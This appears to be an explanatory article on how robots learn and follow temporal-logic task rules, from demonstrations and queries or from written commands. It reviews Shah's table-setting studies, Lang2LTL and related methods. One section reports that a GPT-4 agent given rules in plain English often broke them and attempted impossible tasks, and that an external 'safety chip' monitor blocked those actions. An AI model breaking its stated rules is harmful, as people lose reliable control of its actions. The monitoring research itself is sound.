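Shah and colleagues first tested interactive training with simulated teachers, in a world of up to five waypoints to visit and five threats. They compared three ways of learning from the same number of executions, all starting with two correct demonstrations. One robot then chose its queries by uncertainty sampling, another acted at random and asked for verdicts, and a third received only further demonstrations. The researchers ran 200 trials for each number of queries from one to six, and each trial had a different true formula.

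The robot that chose its queries ended up about as confident as the one that saw only demonstrations, but it was closer to the true formula, and its lead grew with the number of executions. Learning from demonstrations alone could leave a robot confident in the wrong formula.

The size principle can cause this. If formula 2 is true but the teacher happens to place the plate first in five more demonstrations, the probability of formula 1 rises from 30% to 93%. Shah and colleagues suggest such repetition as a possible explanation and compare it to confirmation bias. A single verdict from the teacher on the bowl alone would have exposed the mistake.

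In an earlier version of the experiment, Shah and Shah also tried queries that changed only the most likely formula, which left the robot less certain than uncertainty sampling did. Shah makes a stronger claim for good queries in his research statement, where he reports that the robot came close to certainty about the true formula after eight executions. That level of certainty was hard to reach with demonstrations alone, even with as many as 50.

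These comparisons favour the questioning robot in two ways. The true formulas came from the same prior that the robot used for inference, so its assumptions about likely tasks were correct by construction. The simulated teacher also generated any demonstration that satisfied the formula, regardless of what the robot might learn from it. Shah reports in the same statement that human teachers did better than the simulated one when the robot learned from demonstrations alone. People seem to vary their examples when they know they are teaching, which would reduce the questioning robot's advantage.

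### Twenty-seven teachers

In the user study, participants taught the robot two tasks using five objects. Task 1 was to place all five, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. Task 2 was to place the dinner plate and then the bowl, with the knife and fork optional and the small plate forbidden. Fifteen people taught task 1 in person. The study then moved online because of the pandemic, and twelve more people, six for each task, gave demonstrations by commanding the robot remotely.

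Each participant gave two demonstrations and judged three queries. The robot then set the table three times for each participant as a test, and all 81 settings were correct.

The robot's beliefs about the formula were less accurate than this performance might suggest. The median similarity to the true formula was 0.83. For task 1, the true formula ranked first for 14 of 21 participants, and the top formula was one clause off for four more. For task 2, the true formula ranked first for only two of six participants, and the top formula was one clause off for another two.

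For 11 of the 27 participants, the robot set the table correctly while ranking a wrong formula first. The hedging planner makes this possible because it also follows the rules of less likely formulas. But the test can't detect a rule that the robot has invented. In task 2, a robot that wrongly believed the fork was compulsory would place it every time and pass, because the fork was allowed. The test runs therefore measure whether the robot avoids mistakes, but give little evidence of whether it has learned how much freedom it has. That freedom matters when objects are optional, as the fork was in task 2. Task 2 had the lower median similarity (0.78, against 0.87 for task 1), though six people are too few to establish a difference.

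The study also has no comparison group. Every participant taught a robot that chose its own queries, so only the simulations show that this helps. Because the researchers assigned the tasks, a participant who had just read the rules for setting the table had less room for doubt about a verdict than someone working from their own half-formed preferences.

### Demonstration or verdict

In the study, the teacher always gave two demonstrations and then three verdicts. In Shah's thesis, the robot instead decides at each point whether a demonstration or a verdict would improve its belief more. A verdict gives the robot at most one bit of information, but the robot chooses the execution to be judged. The teacher chooses the demonstration, which is a whole acceptable sequence and can count against many over-strict formulas at once.

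Shah varied how carefully the simulated teacher selected its demonstrations. The robot converged to the true specification even when the teacher made no effort to be instructive, so task experts need not also be good teachers. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposes a similar rule for robots that learn reward functions, in which the robot asks for the type of feedback with the greatest expected information gain.

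This approach depends on the teacher's verdicts being right. Shah and colleagues state that they assume every demonstration is acceptable and every assessment of the robot is correct. If a teacher got 5% of verdicts wrong, about one session in seven would contain a mistake among its three verdicts.

Wrongly approving an action can do more harm than wrongly rejecting one. If a teacher who meant formula 2 wrongly rejects the bowl alone, the robot keeps a needless plate rule and loses some variety. If a teacher who meant formula 1 carelessly approves the bowl alone, the probability of the plate rule may fall so low that the robot stops following the rule. The robot is also unlikely to catch this error later, because it now expects the bowl alone to be acceptable and has little reason to ask about it again while other questions are open.

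Newer methods do not solve the problem. The learner in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* discards every formula that contradicts a label, so one wrong label can permanently eliminate the true formula. Fahim and colleagues allow the learned formula to contradict a set fraction of the labels, which works well with a large collection of traces. With five executions, tolerating one error means letting the learner ignore a fifth of the labels, and the ignored label could be the only one that separates formula 1 from formula 2.

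## From written commands to temporal logic

A person can also tell a robot in words to put the plate down before the bowl. At Brown, from 2022, Shah worked with Jason Xinyu Liu, Stefanie Tellex and others on robots that turn a written command into an LTL formula. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents their main system, Lang2LTL, built for robots that navigate streets and buildings. Earlier translators needed retraining for every new environment, which Lang2LTL avoids by handling place names separately from the rest of the sentence.

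The robot starts with a map database that describes each landmark by details such as its name, street and type of business. Suppose someone tells it, "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank."

1. **Finding the names.** GPT-4, prompted with instructions and examples, picks out the phrases that refer to places: "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. **Matching them to the map.** A language model turns each phrase and each landmark description into a list of numbers, which comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The system picks the closest landmark for each phrase, here a Walmart and a branch of Chase.
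3. **Translating the pattern.** With letters in place of the names, the command becomes "Go to A, but only after visiting B". A much smaller language model, T5, fine-tuned on pairs of sentences and formulas, translates this into F(A) ∧ (¬A U B).
4. **Filling the names back in.** The result is F(walmart) ∧ (¬walmart U chase). The robot must reach the Walmart at some point, and must not be there until it has been to Chase.

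The second clause has the same form as the rule about the fork and the knife. Any planner that accepts LTL can use the formula. T5 receives at most five letters, however many landmarks a city has, so sentences about any kind of place can help train it. While T5 generates a formula, the system blocks symbols that would break the grammar of LTL.

### New places and new sentences

The training sentences cover 15 kinds of task, such as patrolling, visiting places in order and visiting a place at most a set number of times. Liu and colleagues collected 1,156 commands that used letters instead of place names. By swapping the letters, they expanded these to 49,655 sentences describing 2,125 different formulas. For the test, they drew 100 of the sentences for each of 21 cities and replaced the letters with GPT-4's varied descriptions of real landmarks from OpenStreetMap.

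Lang2LTL translated 81.83% of these commands correctly without any training data from the cities. Finding the names and matching them to the map each worked about 98% of the time. The system clearly beat both CopyNet, an earlier neural translator retrained on the same amount of data, and GPT-4, which did the whole translation in one step with an example of every formula pattern in its prompt.

But these commands named new places in familiar kinds of sentence. On street-map commands that crowd workers had written for an earlier project, Lang2LTL got 49% right, barely above the 46% reported for CopyNet. On commands for a simulated indoor world, it got 78%, while a network trained on that world got 96%.

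Liu and colleagues also tested six translation models on formulas, and then on kinds of task, that they had left out of training. Accuracy dropped for all six, most of all on the unseen kinds of task. On those, only GPT-3 and GPT-4, prompted with examples, got a meaningful share right, mainly when the formula was short or shared parts with familiar ones. Even on familiar formulas, the fine-tuned models' most common error was to produce a grammatical formula that matched no known kind of task, which a planner can't distinguish from an intended one.

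Liu and colleagues demonstrated Lang2LTL on Spot, a four-legged robot, in two indoor spaces. It handled 52 of 58 commands correctly, including 12 impossible ones that it rightly refused. Code as Policies, a method in which a language model writes a Python program for the robot, succeeded on 23 of those 52. Comparing the two on only those commands favors Lang2LTL somewhat, since they are the ones it got right. Code as Policies also succeeded on two of the other six, so the fairer comparison is 52 against 25 out of 58. Lang2LTL failed on "visit counter at least six times" but had handled "at least five times" for another landmark, so it had evidently learned a set of patterns rather than the meaning of "at least".

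*Lang2LTL-2* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) added support for spatial descriptions such as "the red car to the right of the bakery", and for photographs of landmarks, which a vision-language model captions. The system translated 93.53% of 21,780 commands correctly in four unfamiliar cities, and a robot carried out 50 commands indoors and outdoors. With nine landmarks on the map, the top-ranked landmark was almost always correct. With 175, it was correct only 78% of the time, because more of them resembled each other. The correct landmark was still nearly always among the top ten, and the spatial relation was usually enough to identify it.

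People wrote the descriptions of places this time, which makes the test more realistic. But the sentence patterns still came from the 2023 collection that T5 had trained on, so T5's 99% accuracy at translating them is no evidence that the problem with unfamiliar sentences is solved.

### Carrying out a formula the robot never trained on

If any sentence can produce a new formula, a robot can't practise each one beforehand. *LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) reuses what the robot learned from other formulas. A trained robot has a separate policy for each state of a task's reward machine. The method cuts these policies into skills and labels each skill with two conditions, one that holds while the skill runs and one that holds when it finishes. Given a new formula, the robot builds the reward machine, deletes every move for which it has no suitable skill, and searches what remains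 for a path to success.

Suppose the robot has learned to fetch an axe and, separately, to fetch wood. It can chain the two skills to follow the command "fetch the axe, then wood". It can't safely use them for "collect no wood until you have the axe", because its route to the axe may cross a square with wood on it, so it doesn't start.

The safety check has two versions. The strict version requires everything a skill's labels allow to fit the new task, so that the task stays in its present state while the skill runs and moves to the intended next state when the skill ends. The relaxed version requires only some overlap, provided that nothing the labels allow leads to permanent failure and that finishing the skill takes the task out of its present state. With either version, the robot may get stuck, but it should not break a rule in a way it can't recover from, as long as the labels are accurate.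 The outcome of every move in the simulated tests was certain, so they give no evidence about a robot that sometimes slips onto the wrong square.

After training on 50 formulas in a Minecraft-like grid, the robot completed more than 90% of 500 new tasks with the relaxed check and never failed one irrecoverably. It did almost perfectly on tasks where any mistake could be corrected, and less well where the order was strict. LTL2Action, a neural-network method trained on the same formulas, failed irrecoverably about as often as a robot acting at random. A Spot robot needed only the skills from two delivery tasks to do eight new ones, and it declined two others that would have risked breaking a rule.

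A robot can also fail because somebody bumps into it. Wang, Figueroa and colleagues (2022) use the example of scooping soup in *Temporal Logic Imitation*. If someone knocks the soup out of the spoon, a robot that copies only the demonstrated motion will carry an empty spoon to the bowl. Wang and colleagues divide the task into stages that sensors can tell apart, such as reaching, scooping and carrying. An automaton built from an LTL formula picks the next stage, so the robot goes back for more soup after a spill.

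The learned motion for a stage always heads for that stage's goal, but it may leave the stage on the way, for instance by tilting the spoon too far. Each time this happens, the robot adds a boundary where it went wrong and bends its motion to stay inside. Wang and colleagues prove that this method satisfies the formula if there are finitely many disturbances, the stages have convex shapes and the robot never lands in a stage it didn't see demonstrated. Six people disturbed a real robot arm in 30 trials, and it eventually succeeded every time. In a reversal of Shah's earlier work, experts supply the formula and demonstrations teach only the movements.

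In *Leveraging Temporal Structure in Task Specifications for POMDP Planning*, Liu, Rosen and colleagues study a robot that knows the formula but not where everything is. If it is told to stay in the kitchen until it finds a water bottle, it keeps a probability for each place the bottle might be. The planner favours actions that move the formula's automaton towards success. In the largest test, in which a rover looks for good rocks, the planner succeeded in 96% of runs after about two hours of planning, while an earlier planner produced nothing in 24 hours.

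### Rules in English and rules in logic

A language model can also control a robot directly, with the rules written into its prompt. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman, Shah and colleagues, 2023) compared this with enforcing the rules as formulas. Its "safety chip" translates each rule into LTL and checks every action the language model proposes. If an action would break a rule, the chip blocks it and sends back an explanation, and the model plans again. The agent ran on GPT-4 in a simulated home, with one to five rules per task.

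| How the agent got its rules | Rooms: task done | Rooms: rules kept | Household jobs: task done | Household jobs: rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| in English | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| in English, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| as formulas, unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| as formulas, checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

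The perfect scores in the bottom row mainly confirm that the monitor works when the formulas and sensors are right, because the chip enforced the same formulas that Yang and colleagues used for scoring, and the simulator gave it the true state of every object. The results with unchecked formulas are a better guide to what a person would get without an expert. With those formulas, the agent kept the rules far more often than it did with rules in English, but translation mistakes stopped it from finishing some jobs. Yang and colleagues leave the checking to people who know LTL, citing Greenman and colleagues for the point that checking a formula is easier than writing one.

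On a real Spot robot with up to ten rules, both methods finished 98% of the tasks, but the agent with English rules followed all the rules in only 34% of runs, compared with 100% for the chip. With more than five rules, the agent with English rules never followed them all. When the rules made a task impossible, that agent attempted it anyway.

These figures describe a GPT-4 model from June 2023, and language models have improved so much since then that 34% is not an estimate of how a robot running on a 2026 model would do. The case for a separate monitor holds up better, because the monitor checks each action in the same way whichever model proposes it. A better model should also make fewer translation errors, so progress helps both approaches.

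Researchers still use logic as an intermediate step between a written command and a robot's actions. *ViTL* (2026) uses temporal logic to guide navigation from natural-language commands, with vision-language models that have had no training for the particular task. This doesn't show how often current systems translate unfamiliar sentences correctly, and the 2023 results suggest that such sentences are a likely source of errors. On Spot, for instance, Lang2LTL mistranslated a command to visit either the bookshelf and then a desk, or the couch, failing to combine the choice with the order.

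### What a sentence settles and what it leaves open

Some task requirements are much easier to state in words than to demonstrate. After 71 demonstrations of setting the table, Shah's inference method could still conclude that the fork must go down before the spoon. The words "in any order" would have ruled that out. Similarly, if nobody touches the phone in any demonstration, the robot can't tell whether touching it is forbidden or irrelevant, but the command "never pick up the phone" makes the prohibition explicit. The patterns in Lang2LTL also include standing instructions of the form "whenever this happens, eventually do that", which the template for demonstrations can't express.

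Demonstrations, on the other hand, contain details that people don't think to mention. Someone who asks a robot to set the table probably won't tell it to keep its arm away from the centrepiece, or how far from the plate to put the fork. A motion-capture recording contains both details, provided an engineer has defined propositions for them. Lang2LTL needs such definitions too, because its map database must specify when the robot counts as "at" the bank.

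Ordinary words can also be ambiguous about the very thing LTL makes precise. "Visit the bank, then the store" has at least three readings among the patterns that Liu and colleagues use:

| Places visited, in order | Store at some point after the bank | No store before the bank | Also only one visit to the bank before the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank, store | true | true | true |
| store, bank, store | true | false | false |
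| bank, park, bank, store | true | true | false |

In their examples, "followed by" has the loosest reading, "not until" the middle one and "in that exact order without repetitions" the strictest. A demonstration that goes straight from the bank to the store fits all three readings, so it can't distinguish between them. One that passes through the store on the way to the bank would fit only the loosest.

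Even specialists have trouble translating "before" into temporal logic. Yang and colleagues illustrate their translator with the rule that the robot must not pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge, and translate it using "until". Taken literally, that translation means the robot fails if it never puts the fish away, even if it leaves the pie alone. In their robot experiment, they translate the same kind of sentence with "weak until", which removes that requirement. We can't tell from grammar alone whether the speaker also wanted the fish put away.

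Shah's earlier robots would have kept both possibilities and given each a probability. Lang2LTL instead chooses one formula, and one landmark for each phrase. If two branches of Starbucks have the same description, it picks one at random. Lang2LTL-2 considers ten candidates for each phrase, but it also chooses one before the planner starts. Because the planner receives only one interpretation, the robot can't hedge against others or ask which was meant, even when the sentence was unclear.

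Shah's planning method doesn't require this, because it accepts any set of formulas with probabilities, from any source. Suppose a translator gave the loosest reading of "the bank, then the store" a probability of 0.6 and the middle reading 0.4. The hedging planner would normally send the robot to the bank first, which satisfies both readings. The probabilities derived from the sentence would serve as the prior, which demonstrations could then update in the usual way.

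Reliable probabilities are hard to get because a language model can assign a high probability to a wrong translation. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that draws on a model's record on sample cases to control how often its answers miss the correct one. This guarantee holds only if new commands resemble the samples, so it is weakest for the unfamiliar sentences on which Lang2LTL performed worst. When a command could refer to either of two identical Starbucks branches, Liu and colleagues propose the simpler remedy of having the robot ask which one the user means.
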